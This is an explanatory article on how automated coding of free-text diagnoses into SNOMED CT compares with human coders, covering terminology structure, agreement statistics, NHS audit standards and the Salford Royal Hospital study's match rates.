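# How automated coding of free-text diagnoses compares with human coders

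## What coding a diagnosis involves

Clinical coding translates what a clinician wrote about a patient into codes from a standard list. *Building healthcare software*, NHS Digital's guide for people who build systems for England's National Health Service (NHS), gives the example of the code 19829001, which stands for "lung disorder", "pulmonary disease" and the Swedish "lungsjukdom". Once a diagnosis is coded, a computer can count it, find every patient who has it, raise an alert about it or use it to work out a hospital's payments. Trained people have long coded diagnoses by hand, but software can now do it too, and the practical question is how close its codes come to an expert's.

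The comparison between automated and human coding matters most where diagnoses have not yet been coded. English general practices record diagnoses as codes, but hospital outpatient clinics often leave them in letters as free text, with no code attached. Del-Pinto, Demetriou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the consistency, quality and challenges in manual and automated coding*, point out that there is therefore no national picture of which diagnoses outpatients have, although hospital and other secondary care took 72% of the NHS commissioning budget in 2016. The main argument for automated coding is that coding decades of old letters by hand is impractical.

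In the preprint of the same study, Del-Pinto, Demetriou and colleagues (2023) reprint a model of such a letter from the UK's Professional Records Standards Body. A rheumatologist writes to a general practitioner about a Miss Gently and lists her diagnoses by number. The first is "Multiple joint pain - no evidence of inflammatory arthritis". The other four are fatigue, a sleep disturbance, type 1 diabetes and hypothyroidism (an underactive thyroid). A paragraph of history follows, which mentions wrist pain since December 2016 and tingling in the forearms, but a coder who works from the list does not code these symptoms.

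### The terminology

The NHS requires its providers to record clinical information in SNOMED CT, a very large clinical vocabulary. Its basic unit is the concept, a single clinical meaning with its own number. NHS England's *Clinical coding* (2023) gives the example of myocardial infarction, which is concept 22298006. Each concept carries several descriptions, the phrases people use for it, so that a search for "heart attack" or "cardiac infarction" leads to the same number.

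The most important relationship between concepts for coding is "is a", which links a child concept to a more general parent. A concept can have any number of children and more than one parent. Bacterial pneumonia, for example, is both a kind of infective pneumonia and a kind of bacterial lower respiratory infection. *SNOMED CT Basics*, an introduction from SNOMED International, the not-for-profit body that owns the terminology, explains that this design lets a clinician record a diagnosis in detail and an analyst later retrieve it at a broader level. Researchers can also use the hierarchy to grade mistakes by counting the parent-child steps between the code a coder chose and the code the experts wanted.

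Diagnoses are in the Clinical Finding branch of SNOMED CT, which also includes symptoms such as headache. Procedures, organisms, body structures and other kinds of concept have their own branches. The January 2017 international edition, which Del-Pinto and colleagues used, had 107,465 codes in Clinical Finding alone. That is too many to memorise, so coders type a few letters of a phrase into a browser and then look through the parents and children of the results.

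### From a line of text to a code

For their experiment at Salford Royal Hospital, Del-Pinto and colleagues wrote a guideline that lists the coder's steps in order. The coder first checks that the line contains anything to code, because real lists include stray entries such as "weight" or "history". Next, the coder searches for one existing concept that covers the whole description, trying synonyms, spelled-out abbreviations or a shorter phrase if the first search finds nothing. If that fails, the coder looks for separate conditions in the line and searches for each. The coder starts combining codes only after these steps.

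Most of Miss Gently's list is easy to code. Fatigue, sleep disturbance and hypothyroidism each name one thing. "Type 1 diabetes" could also be coded under the broader concept of diabetes mellitus, but the coder chooses the narrower concept because the text supports it. The opening line is harder because it mentions both pain in several joints and inflammatory arthritis, which the rheumatologist has ruled out. The coder assigns a code only for the joint pain, because a code for inflammatory arthritis would wrongly record it as a diagnosis.

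Coders repeatedly have to decide how specific a code should be. Under the Salford guideline, they should prefer the child code over its parent where the child applies. If they cannot decide between two children of the same parent, they should use the parent. For example, a coder who cannot tell whether a patient has rheumatic or senile arteritis should record arteritis. Coders must also not infer a diagnosis that the text does not state. A line that mentions inflammatory arthritis and psoriasis may suggest psoriatic arthritis to a rheumatologist, but only the general code for inflammatory arthritis is allowed. Operations are a common source of this mistake. "Cataract surgery" justifies a code for cataract because the text includes the word, but "CABG", the abbreviation for a coronary bypass, does not justify a code for coronary disease, even though the coder could safely guess it.

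Some lines name two conditions, such as "anxiety and depression", and need two codes. Together, these form the coder's code set for that line, which an evaluator compares with the reference answer. Del-Pinto and colleagues call such entries multi-finding lines and the simpler ones single-finding lines. The code for anxiety in this example is 48694002 (anxiety as a finding) in the body of the article but 197480006 (anxiety disorder) in the guideline. Both are real codes and defensible readings of the word, but a strict comparison would mark one of them wrong.

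### One code or a combination

SNOMED CT often has a single ready-made code, called a pre-coordinated code, for a qualified diagnosis. "Severe asthma", for example, is one concept (370221004), so a coder who finds it doesn't need to record "asthma" and "severe" separately. Where no such concept exists, the coder can combine codes to express the meaning, which is called post-coordination. The Salford guideline gives the example of "severe headache", which is recorded with one code for headache and another for the modifier "severe".

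A proper post-coordinated expression combines concepts according to a grammar. In SNOMED International's *Precoordination and Postcoordination*, "pain in left arm" becomes the concept for pain in an upper limb, followed by the attribute "laterality" with the value "left". This lets SNOMED CT express far more than it lists, because it doesn't need a separate concept for every disorder at every site. The parts of a post-coordinated expression make up a single diagnosis, unlike the two codes for "Anxiety and depression", which record two.

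Some coding decisions look arbitrary to outsiders because they depend on which ready-made codes exist. Under the Salford guideline, "pancreatitis due to gallstone" gets a single code that includes the cause, because SNOMED CT has one. SNOMED CT has no such code for "pancreatitis due to infection", so it is coded only as pancreatitis.

Coders at Salford could add qualifiers, but Del-Pinto and colleagues removed them before scoring and compared only codes from the Clinical Finding branch. Their results therefore concern the core diagnosis and give little information about how well people or programs record which side of the body a problem is on, or whether the clinician was sure. The researchers also note that most automated systems do not attempt post-coordination.

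### Records and statistics

ICD-10, the tenth revision of the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases, sorts diseases into groups using about 18,000 codes. NHS Digital illustrates the difference from SNOMED CT with heart failure. SNOMED CT has one code for stage B congestive heart failure due to ischaemic cardiomyopathy and another for acute on chronic right-sided congestive heart failure. To a doctor, these describe different patients, but both have the same ICD-10 code, I50.0 (congestive heart failure).

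That loss of detail is deliberate. Someone who counts admissions or pays a hospital for them needs groups that stay stable from year to year and cover every case. SNOMED International's *What is the difference between a classification such as ICD-10 or ICPC* (2020) attributes this full coverage to leftover categories such as "not elsewhere classified". A clinician treating the patient, however, needs the detail. NHS Digital estimates that one episode of care might yield three or four classification codes but dozens or even hundreds of terminology codes.

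The NHS publishes maps from SNOMED CT to ICD-10, so in principle a hospital can record the detailed SNOMED CT code once and derive the ICD-10 code used for statistics. The maps run in that direction only, because an ICD-10 code such as I50.0 doesn't specify which kind of heart failure the patient had. In hospitals that use the maps, software shows the suggested ICD-10 code and a clinical coder still checks it.

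### A line and a hospital stay

Coding a hospital stay also requires more work than coding a single line. NHS England's *National Clinical Coding Standards ICD-10 5th Edition for Morbidity Coding* (2024) sets out the English rules. A coder assigns ICD-10 codes to each episode within the stay from the medical record, which includes handwritten notes, discharge letters, histology reports and test results. For each diagnostic statement, the coder identifies the lead term, looks it up in the classification's alphabetical index, and checks the tentative code given there against the full tabular list and its notes. If the record has too little detail to support a code, the coder must ask the consultant.

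Besides looking up codes, the coder has to decide which conditions to code. The standards require the coder to include every condition that affected care during the episode and leave out old problems that did not. The codes must then go in the right order, with the main condition treated listed first. NHS England therefore assesses accuracy in three ways (the individual codes, the set of codes as a whole and their order) and warns that a list can describe an episode wrongly even if each code in it is correct.

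A coder working from a line in a diagnosis list skips nearly all of this, because somebody has already found the diagnosis, judged it worth mentioning and written it in a few words. Del-Pinto and colleagues chose the list so that they could test coding separately from the ability to spot diagnoses in a long narrative. A program that does well on their lines may therefore still do badly on the full record of a hospital stay, where it can miss a condition on page forty or code one that no longer matters. Their test could also underrate a program, since confusing the two heart failure codes is a mistake in SNOMED CT but not in ICD-10.

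Coding rules also differ, so the same words can have different correct codes. For example, "Likely primary Raynaud's" describes a suspected disorder of the circulation in the fingers and toes. A Salford coder records the disorder with a qualifier for "probable", and since the analysis drops qualifiers, the line counts as Raynaud's. ICD-10-CM, the US version of the classification, has a different rule for outpatient coders. The *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026), issued by two federal health agencies, CMS and NCHS, prohibit them from coding a diagnosis documented as "probable" or "suspected". They code the symptoms or test results instead. Under the same guidelines, hospitals follow a different practice. Software or a person trained on one set of rules will look inaccurate under another.

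For these reasons, an accuracy figure needs to be reported with the terminology used, the length of the text and whose coding rules were followed. Without these details, accuracy on a diagnosis list is a poor predictor of accuracy in coding for hospital billing.

### Four kinds of software

The oldest approach is matching against a dictionary. The program tidies the text, expands abbreviations it recognises and looks for phrases that appear in a stored list, usually choosing the longest match. It then returns the code already assigned to that phrase. A plain dictionary uses the terminology's own descriptions. An interface terminology is a richer collection of phrases clinicians actually write, which specialists have linked to standard concepts in advance. Del-Pinto and colleagues tested a program that uses one, Concept Tagger from the American company Intelligent Medical Objects. Matching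 is fast, and a person can trace every code back to a phrase. It works less well where wording is new or where an abbreviation has two meanings, such as "MI", which may be a heart attack or a leaking mitral valve.

A developer trains a classifier on a large number of texts that human coders have already coded. A learning program adjusts the classifier's internal weights until its output resembles the coders' work. For a new text, the classifier calculates a score for every code in its training data and assigns those that pass a set threshold. Researchers call this multi-label classification because one text can receive several codes, and they apply it both to whole documents and to single mentions of a disease. A standard classifier cannot assign a code that was missing from its training data, and it has few examples of rare codes to learn from. This is a serious limit when there are more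 than 100,000 clinical findings to choose from. The classifier also learns the habits of the people who coded the examples, including their omissions.

A large language model can produce a code without looking it up in a list. The user gives it the diagnosis and asks for the code, and the model generates the code piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of the text so far. Anything it has retained about codes comes from its training documents. Such a model can usually work out what a misspelled or oddly phrased diagnosis means. However, a SNOMED CT identifier is a long string of digits that contains no information about the disease, and a model can interpret the diagnosis correctly and still write an identifier that belongs to something else or does not exist.

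To avoid codes that don't exist, a system can have the language model choose from a list instead of recalling codes from memory. A program first picks out the findings in the text. It then searches the terminology for each one and retrieves a shortlist of candidates, often by converting phrases into lists of numbers that are close together when the meanings are similar. The language model receives the original text and the shortlist, and selects the best fit. A final check can reject any answer that was not on the list. A person using a terminology browser works in much the same way. The model can't select the right concept if the search misses it, and may still select a similar concept when the right one is on the shortlist.

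Real products mix these methods, but a result for one method is weak evidence about another. The Salford experiment, for example, tested an interface terminology on letters from 2013 to 2017, so its results can't establish how a current language model would code the same lines.

### Precision, recall and F1

Researchers need a gold standard to score any coder, human or software. This is a set of reference codes, ideally ones that experts have agreed on. The simplest measure is the exact match, the share of lines where the coder's codes are identical to the reference codes. Many studies instead report precision (the share of assigned codes that are correct), recall (the share of correct codes that the coder assigned) and F1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, or twice their product divided by their sum, and is low if either is low.

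Suppose the gold standard for Miss Gently's list has five codes, one for each line. A program returns six. It gets joint pain, fatigue, sleep disturbance and hypothyroidism right. It misses the words "no evidence of" and adds inflammatory arthritis, and it codes her type 1 diabetes only as diabetes mellitus. Four of its six codes are right, so precision is 4/6, or 0.67. It found four of the five gold-standard codes, so recall is 4/5, or 0.80. F1 is 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80), or 0.73.

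The program's vague diabetes code counts as two errors, a wrong code and a missing one. The code for arthritis, which Miss Gently does not have, counts only as a wrong code, though it is arguably the worse error to have in her record. Correcting only the diabetes code would raise F1 to 0.91, compared with 0.80 for deleting only the arthritis code. The same output scores 60% by exact match, because the code sets for two of the five lines differ from the reference.

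## How often human coders agree with one another

Researchers score coding software against codes that people assigned. If two competent coders give the same diagnosis different codes, a program that matches one of them will be wrong by the other's standard. Researchers measure how often coders disagree by having several people code the same text without seeing each other's answers.

### Independent coding of the same text

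For *Variation of SNOMED CT Coding of Clinical Research Concepts Among Coding Experts*, Andrews, Richesson and Krischer (2007) sent the same 319 question-and-answer pairs, taken from the forms of 15 rare-disease studies, to three companies that sell SNOMED CT coding. The companies had to code the core concept of each question and could combine codes. The researchers found no significant agreement, even when they defined agreement very liberally. Miñarro-Giménez, Martínez-Costa and colleagues (2018), in *Qualitative analysis of manual annotations of clinical text with SNOMED CT*, put the companies' agreement on the same concepts at 33%.

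Physicians did a little better in an experiment by Chiang and colleagues (2006), also summarised by Miñarro-Giménez and colleagues. Three physicians agreed fully in 44% of cases when using one terminology browser and 53% when using another, so the search tool seems to matter as well as the coder. Hwang and colleagues also had three physicians code ophthalmology cases, but later papers report different results for that study. Miñarro-Giménez and colleagues give 44% for agreement among all three, while Vikström, Skånér and colleagues (2007), in *Mapping the categories of the Swedish primary health care version of ICD-10*, give 35% for three coders and 43% for two. Figures for two and three coders are not comparable, because adding a third coder can only reduce the number of unanimous answers.

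Miñarro-Giménez and colleagues' own data come from ASSESS CT, a European Union project on whether SNOMED CT would suit health records across Europe. Two coders worked through 20 short passages of English clinical text from documents such as discharge summaries and autopsy reports. The project recruited physicians and final-year medical students, without requiring experience with a terminology, and trained them with a written guideline and webinars. Two coding experts then wrote reference codes. The passages contained 231 codable phrases, and an answer counted as a match only if it contained exactly the same codes.

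| Outcome | Phrases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders match the reference | 50 | 22% |
| Only the first coder matches it | 39 | 17% |
| Only the second coder matches it | 50 | 22% |
| Neither matches it, but the coders match each other | 17 | 7% |
| Neither matches it, and the coders differ | 75 | 32% |

The two coders agreed on 67 phrases, or 29%. The experts preferred a different answer for a quarter of those phrases, so agreement between two coders doesn't prove that they are right.

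If a program returned the reference codes for all 231 phrases, it would score 39% against the first coder and 43% against the second. An evaluator who had only one coder's work would conclude that this perfect program gets most phrases wrong. The other human coder would score only 29% on the same test, and the program's score means little without that comparison.

These figures are probably near the low end for agreement between human coders. The coders had to code procedures, drugs, anatomy and qualifiers as well as diagnoses, and the experts, who could see both coders' answers, looked for more precise codes even where the two agreed. Short diagnosis lines are easier. Del-Pinto and colleagues compared only the core clinical findings at Salford, where two rheumatologists chose identical codes for 73% of the lines they had both coded.

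### Correcting for chance

All of these figures are percentage agreement, the share of items on which coders gave the same answer. The measure is easy to understand, but two people who guess will sometimes agree, and they will agree often if there are few answers to choose from. Cohen's kappa, a statistic for two coders, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

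Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

In the Swedish study by Vikström and colleagues, a primary care physician and a health informatician independently matched each of the 972 categories in the Swedish primary care version of ICD-10 to the best-fitting SNOMED CT concept, then rated the fit. The first coder rated 829 matches as completely concordant and 127 as partly concordant, and the second rated 854 and 114. The coders gave the same rating 89% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.49.

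The first coder rated 87% of the rated matches "completely concordant" and the second rated 88% that way. If each had rated at random in those proportions, both would have chosen "completely" for 0.87 × 0.88, or 0.77, of the matches and "partly" for 0.13 × 0.12, or 0.02. Before rounding, these add up to a chance agreement of 0.78. Kappa is then (0.89 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78), or 0.50, which differs from the published figure only by rounding.

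Kappa is this low despite 89% agreement because most of the agreement concerned easy cases. By the same numbers, of the matches that at least one coder rated as only partly concordant, about four in ten received that rating from both. The coders agreed that most matches were good but often disagreed about which ones were poor, and an evaluator usually wants to find the poor ones.

Correcting for chance agreement makes much less difference when coders choose from thousands of codes, because two people who guess will rarely pick the same one. Vikström and colleagues cite a nursing study in which 58% agreement on codes gave a kappa of 0.53. They also cite a study in which two reviewers judging automatic mappings to SNOMED CT had 91.8% agreement but a kappa of 0.49. The plain percentage is therefore a fair guide for exact codes, but it can greatly overstate agreement on verdicts such as "acceptable"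 and "not acceptable".

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha, like Cohen's kappa, is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, and 0.8 is a common benchmark for good agreement. Unlike Cohen's kappa, it can handle more than two coders and missing answers, and a researcher can set it to treat some disagreements as smaller than others. *Quantitative analysis of manual annotation of clinical text samples* (Miñarro-Giménez, Cornet and colleagues, 2019) used a version that gives partial credit when two code sets overlap. For the two English-language coders in ASSESS CT, alpha was 0.64 when only the codes had to match and 0.37 when the coders also had to agree on how fully the codes covered the text.

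The same coders agreed no better when they used a set of other terminologies that excluded SNOMED CT (alpha was 0.64 and 0.36), so SNOMED CT's size may not explain the disagreement. The researchers gave no credit when coders chose different codes with similar meanings, so their figures may understate how much the coders agreed.

### Why coders disagree

For each phrase on which a coder departed from the reference, Miñarro-Giménez and colleagues assigned the departure to one or more of five causes. They blamed human issues 156 times, gaps in the guideline 38 times, the structure of SNOMED CT and its confusing synonyms 22 times each, and the language of the text nine times.

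The paper describes most of the disagreements as simple carelessness, such as typing and copying errors, but this is an impression and not a count. Nobody asked the coders why they had chosen a code, and the paper groups these errors under the same heading as lack of medical knowledge, undeciphered abbreviations and failed searches. One coder read "MVT qd" as a daily multivitamin when the letters stood for three cancer drugs. The search tool was another problem because it found "chronic intractable pain" only if the coder typed a wildcard character before "intractable pain".

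When a program's score depends on one person's codes, each of that person's slips counts as an error by the program. If the slips are random, they lower every program's score by a similar amount, so the test may still rank programs in the right order but understate their accuracy. This is the easiest problem to fix, because a second coder will rarely make the same slip on the same line, and most slips are obvious once somebody compares the two answers.

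A second coder doesn't solve the problem of overlapping concepts in SNOMED CT. "Malignant lymphoma" exists both as a disorder and as an abnormality of tissue, and "worried" has the synonym "anxious cognitions", which is hard to distinguish from anxiety. For "former smoker", one coder used the concept "ex-smoker" and the other combined "smoker" with "in the past". These mean practically the same thing, but a computer cannot infer that because SNOMED CT doesn't define "ex-smoker" in terms of time. Miñarro-Giménez and colleagues found no disagreement in their data that logical reasoning over the terminology could resolve.

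A fair test of software therefore has to accept every defensible code or ask clinicians to judge the program's answer directly. Giving partial credit for near misses works when one code is the parent of the other. But the two lymphoma concepts are in different branches of the hierarchy, so counting the steps between them would make a trivial difference look like a serious mistake.

Incomplete guidelines cause more systematic disagreements. The ASSESS CT guideline had no rule on whether "blood pressure", mentioned without a value, is a finding or something to be measured, and the two coders chose differently. Either choice would work if every coder made it. A coder without a rule tends to develop a habit, and comparisons with that coder then favour a program trained on the coder's earlier work over one that follows an equally sensible convention. Adding coders from the same office won't reveal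 the problem if they share the habit. The remedy is a written rule that applies to both people and software.

Ambiguous text accounts for the fewest cases, although the count would be higher if it included abbreviations such as "MVT". In "wounds on the left eyelid and chin", "wounds" applies to the chin too, and a coder who misses this records a wound of the eyelid and, separately, a chin. That phrase has a correct reading, but when a line supports two readings, adding coders cannot settle which is right, because only the clinician who wrote it knows what it meant. A good program might send such a line to a person for checking, but exact match scores that the same as a wrong code.

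How much each cause of disagreement matters depends on who is coding. The Swedish coders had long experience with terminologies and were working on their own research project. They made some slips, such as dropping the word "acute" from "acute otitis media", but Vikström and colleagues put most of their disagreements down to vague ICD-10 categories and to clusters of similar SNOMED CT concepts, such as congenital anomaly of the digestive system, of the digestive tract and of a digestive organ. In the ICD-10 chapter on contacts with health services, which has categories like "person consulting for explanation of investigation findings", the coders chose the same concept only 23% of the time.

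### Rules, tools and discussion

The Swedish trial also tested whether better rules would improve agreement. The researchers divided the 972 categories at random into three sets and wrote new rules after the first and second. The two coders chose the same concept for 69% of categories in the first set and 83% in the third. Practice may explain some of the improvement, and the gain between the second and third sets was not statistically significant. The coders still disagreed on 17% of categories in the third set, although both were experienced and had written the rules themselves.

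Software can also increase agreement between coders. Varghese, Sandmann and Dugas (2018), in *Web-Based Information Infrastructure Increases the Interrater Reliability of Medical Coders*, studied six final-year medical students, whom they call medical experts. None had coded before with the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a collection of more than three million concepts that includes SNOMED CT. Three coded free-text entry criteria for clinical trials, and the other three coded items from structured hospital forms.

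The students first searched for codes unaided. They then had an hour's training with a tool that suggests the codes earlier coders chose for similar wording, and coded a new set of forms. The tool draws its suggestions from more than 300,000 coded items. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for each stage, with the number of items in brackets.

| Material | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Free text, all items | 0.19 (142) | 0.43 (150) |
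| Free text, each coder used one code | 0.64 (20) | 0.78 (67) |
| Free text, other items | 0.12 (122) | 0.16 (83) |
| Structured forms, all items | 0.50 (159) | 0.62 (151) |

Agreement on free text more than doubled, but it barely changed for items that needed several codes. Most of the improvement came from coders with the tool finding a single ready-made code far more often, because people agree much better on single codes. The study had no control group, and the students had had two weeks of practice by the second stage, so it is uncertain how much of the gain came from the tool.

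Such agreement also does not show that the codes are accurate. Coders who accept the same suggestion will agree even if it is wrong, and Varghese and colleagues did not check whether the codes were correct. If the people who write the reference codes for an evaluation have seen a program's suggestions, the program will score well partly because they copied those suggestions.

Discussion has the largest effect on agreement. In the nursing study that Vikström and colleagues cite, agreement rose from 58% to 68% after the coders corrected mistakes and to 93% after they discussed the remaining disagreements. In *Visibility of Community Nursing Within an Administrative Health Classification System*, two coders matched 187 nursing concepts to a classification of health interventions. They agreed on 47% at first and on all of them after rounds of discussion. Some of this increase is persuasion, and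 an agreed code may only be the one that the more confident coder preferred. But the size of the increase suggests that coders can settle most disagreements, and it is the main reason to score software against an agreed gold standard rather than one person's first attempt.

### Audits and accuracy thresholds

Hospitals instead assess their coders by having an auditor read the records for a sample of finished episodes of care and check the codes against national standards. NHS England's *Data Security Standard 1* (2023) set the following minimum accuracy for English hospital trusts, with the same thresholds for procedures as for diagnoses.

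| Type of trust | Main diagnosis | Secondary diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Acute, standard met | 90% | 80% |
| Acute, standard exceeded | 95% | 90% |
| Mental health, standard met | 85% | 75% |
| Mental health, standard exceeded | 90% | 80% |

A trust must reach the threshold in every category to attain a level. Wales uses the same 90% and 80% minimums, and according to Digital Health and Care Wales' *Clinical Coding Audit Methodology*, coders must also score at least 90% in their national qualification exam.

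Actual results have sometimes been close to these limits. HFMA's *Boost for accuracy but coding errors remain*, a news item from the association for NHS finance staff, reports that the error rate in national audits of four specialties, including general medicine and cardiology, fell from 16% to 11% in the years after 2007. For 2012/13, the Audit Commission, then England's watchdog for local public spending, reported that errors affected the price in 8.0% of the inpatient care it checked. That figure excludes errors that didn't change the price. Auditors found particular problems with secondary diagnoses, the conditions a patient has besides the main one.

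The 90% accuracy in hospital audits and the 33% agreement among the three coding companies measure different things. Hospital coders use the much smaller ICD-10 and train on one detailed set of national rules. The auditor also sees the hospital's codes, and someone checking existing codes will accept many that they would not have chosen themselves. A program that scores 75% against a coder who has not seen its output is therefore not necessarily worse than a hospital department that scores 90% in its audit.

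The audit sample can also be small. An acute trust must check at least 200 episodes a year, or 2% of its episodes if that is fewer. With 200 main diagnoses, a result of 90% has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the minimum audit can't reliably distinguish a trust at 88% from one at 92%. The same limit applies to a test of software on 200 lines.

Auditors also count errors that no coder could have avoided. NHS England asks them to record whether the coder or the documentation caused each error, but both kinds of error lower the trust's score. CHKS's *The quality of clinical coding in the NHS* recommends discharge summaries that contain a definitive diagnosis and all relevant conditions, and a process for updating codes when a histology report arrives after the coding deadline. Software that reads the same incomplete record will make many of the same errors.

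In Wales, auditors report superfluous codes separately and leave them out of the error percentage, because deciding which conditions are relevant to an episode takes judgement. This may be reasonable for human coders, who have little time to add unneeded codes, but a program can add them easily. If a program listed every old condition in a patient's notes, the extra codes would not raise its error percentage under the Welsh method, so anyone using the method to evaluate software would need to report precision as well.

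## Exact and near matches with a clinician panel's codes

Researchers have seldom had people and software code the same real diagnoses and scored both against codes that clinicians agreed on. Del-Pinto and colleagues did this at Salford Royal Hospital and published the results in PLOS ONE in August 2025. On average, two doctors matched the agreed codes exactly on 78% of lines, and the software matched them on 62%. According to the abstract, the humans "slightly" outperformed the software. Detailed counts in the appendix to the 2023 preprint allow a stricter test, which shows a clear gap in exact matches and a less certain one when near misses count as correct.

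### The lines and the people who coded them

The researchers began with a random sample of 100 letters that the hospital's rheumatology department wrote between 2013 and 2017. The hospital's digital team copied the diagnosis list from each letter, checked it for identifying details and shuffled the lines so that neighbouring ones rarely belonged to the same patient. Removing blank lines and stray formatting left 708 lines, which ranged from 2 characters ("MI") to 188, with a median of 28.

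Coders A and B were practising rheumatologists. Coder A coded 482 lines and coder B coded 517, including 291 that both coded without knowing which lines they shared. The software, Concept Tagger from Intelligent Medical Objects (IMO), processed all 708 lines. The doctors and the software had to code each line in isolation. This probably made the task harder for the doctors than it would be in practice, where they can often tell from the rest of the letter what "MI" stands for.

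A panel then wrote the gold standard for 130 of the 291 shared lines. Its members were the two coders, two more rheumatologists and a general physician from outside the hospital, and the general physician decided when the others could not agree. They discussed each line and had access to a SNOMED CT browser and both coders' codes. They rejected 27 lines because the text was too vague to code ("Allergy") or described something other than a diagnosis, such as a procedure. Another line was a duplicate, which left 102.

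The rejected lines made up a fifth of the sample. Without them, the results don't show how often the software assigns a diagnosis to a line that doesn't contain one. A hospital running the software on complete lists would need to know this.

Del-Pinto and colleagues deleted codes from outside the Clinical Finding branch and mistyped codes that don't exist in SNOMED CT. If this left either code set empty for a line, they dropped the line from that comparison. Coder A lost four of the 102 lines this way, and coder B and the software lost three each. The researchers call such answers errors but leave them out of the match rates. Counting them as misses would lower the exact-match rate from 74% to 72% for coder A, from 82% to 79% for coder B and from 62% to 60% for the software, so the choice hardly affects the comparison.

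### Counting the steps between two code sets

Exact matching treats a code that is slightly too broad the same as a code for an unrelated disease. The researchers therefore also measured each answer's distance from the gold standard, counting the parent-child steps on the shortest path between them. Two children of the same parent are two steps apart, one up to the parent and one down.

For code sets, the preprint's appendix gives this formula:

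D(X, Y) = (sum of d(x, Y) for every code x in X + sum of d(y, X) for every code y in Y) / |X ∪ Y|

Here d(x, Y) is the distance from code x to the closest code in set Y, and |X ∪ Y| is the number of distinct codes across the two sets. Because the formula compares each code only with its closest counterpart, a line doesn't score badly just for mentioning two unrelated conditions. If one coder leaves a condition out, the other coder's code for it has no close counterpart, and the distance rises.

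In the preprint's first example, the text is "Left shoulder tendonitis and a fractured clavicle". One code set contains "shoulder tendinitis" and "fracture of clavicle". The other contains the same fracture code and the broader "disorder of tendon of shoulder region", which is two steps above "shoulder tendinitis". In the second example, the text is "Previous right knee meniscal repair with secondary osteoarthritis". One code set contains "osteoarthritis of knee" and "secondary osteoarthritis", and the other contains only "osteoarthritis of knee". The two osteoarthritis codes share a parent, so they are two steps apart.

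| | Shoulder and clavicle | Osteoarthritis |
|---|---|---|
| Distances from the codes in set 1 | 2 and 0 | 0 and 2 |
| Distances from the codes in set 2 | 2 and 0 | 0 |
| Sum of distances | 4 | 2 |
| Different codes in the two sets together | 3 | 2 |
| Result of the printed formula | 4/3 | 1 |
| Result according to the preprint | 1 | 1 |

The printed formula gives the preprint's answer for osteoarthritis but not for the shoulder. The fracture code appears in both shoulder sets, so the formula adds its distance twice but counts the code only once in the denominator. Dividing by the total number of codes listed, with repeats, would give 4/4, or 1, for the shoulder, and would fit the preprint's description of the measure as an average. But it would give 2/3 for osteoarthritis, where the preprint has 1. Averaging over the codes in set 1 alone gives 1 in both examples, but the result then depends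 on which set comes first. If the osteoarthritis sets were swapped, the distance would be 0 even though the sets differ.

It is unclear from the preprint which calculation produced the results, but this matters little for the main findings. When each coder gives one code, all three calculations return the plain number of steps. Under the printed formula, and under an average over all listed codes, only identical sets have a distance of 0. The uncertainty therefore affects near misses on lines with several codes, which were 20 of the software's 99 lines.

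A more general weakness is that averaging dilutes errors. Suppose a program adds a false diagnosis six steps from the nearest correct code. If it also returns the only code in the gold standard, the printed formula gives a distance of 6/2, or 3. If the gold standard contains three codes and the program returns all three plus the same false diagnosis, the distance is 6/4, or 1.5.

Counting steps also assumes that each step represents about the same difference in meaning, which the review *Semantic Similarity in Biomedical Ontologies* says is seldom true of biological hierarchies. One step can separate two nearly identical conditions where editors have divided the hierarchy finely, and two very different ones elsewhere. *PCEtoFHIR*, a paper on storing combined SNOMED CT expressions, uses a measure by Sánchez and Batet, who argue that the shortest path captures only part of what two concepts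 with several parents share. Their measure instead calculates the proportion of the two concepts' ancestors that they don't have in common.

Path length does carry some information about meaning. *Semantic similarity in the biomedical domain* compared several measures with human ratings of 29 pairs of medical terms. Two measures that use path length in SNOMED CT had a correlation of 0.66 with medical coders' ratings, but only 0.54 and 0.50 with physicians' ratings. With so few pairs, the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, path length would be a poorer guide to how a panel of doctors judges similarity than to how professional coders do.

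How a measure accounts for the number of codes can matter as much as how it uses the hierarchy. Del-Pinto and colleagues cite Girardi, Wartner and colleagues (2016), who developed a distance between code sets to find similar patients and tested it on 836 people in *Using concept hierarchies to improve calculation of patient similarity*. In *Improving ICD-based semantic similarity by accounting for varying degrees of comorbidity*, Schneider, Adler and colleagues (2023) compared 80 such methods on the ICD-10 codes of 29 patients with pancreatic cancer, checking each against one specialist's ratings of how alike the patients were. The best method's correlation with the ratings rose from 0.49 to 0.75 when the researchers corrected it for the number of codes per patient. Dice, a simple measure that ignores the hierarchy and is equivalent to F1 for two code sets, reached 0.68 and beat most of the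 elaborate methods. These patients had 35 codes each on average, far more than a line in a diagnosis list, so the ranking may not hold for Salford.

### Match rates

The table shows how close each coder came to the gold standard. Each row includes the lines in the row above.

| Share of lines | Coder A | Coder B | Average of A and B | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 74% | 82% | 78% | 62% |
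| Within one step | 83% | 89% | 86% | 76% |
| Within two steps | 90% | 95% | 92% | 83% |
| Within three steps | 93% | 96% | 94% | 88% |

The software matched exactly on 61 of 99 lines (61.6%), which the preprint's abstract gives as 61% and its main text as 62%. It missed the exact answer on 38% of lines, compared with 22% for the doctors, or about 1.8 times as often, so "slightly" understates the difference. Counting answers one step away as matches narrows the gap from 16 percentage points to 10. However, 12% of the software's answers were more than three steps away, twice the doctors' 6%.

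The two doctors' disagreements limited how high their scores could go, because at most one of them could match the gold standard on a line they coded differently. They gave identical code sets on 71 of the 97 lines where both had a valid answer (73%), so their average exact-match score could not have exceeded 87%. They were within one step of each other on 81% of the lines. Exact agreement was also 73% on a larger group of 227 lines, most of which never went to the panel, so the gold-standard lines don't seem to have been unusually easy or hard.

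Results were much worse on lines with several findings.

| | Coder A | Coder B | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-finding lines compared | 85 | 84 | 79 |
| Exact match | 86% | 89% | 77% |
| Within one step | 92% | 94% | 91% |
| Multi-finding lines compared | 13 | 15 | 20 |
| Exact match | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Within one step | 23% | 60% | 15% |
| Within three steps | 62% | 87% | 55% |

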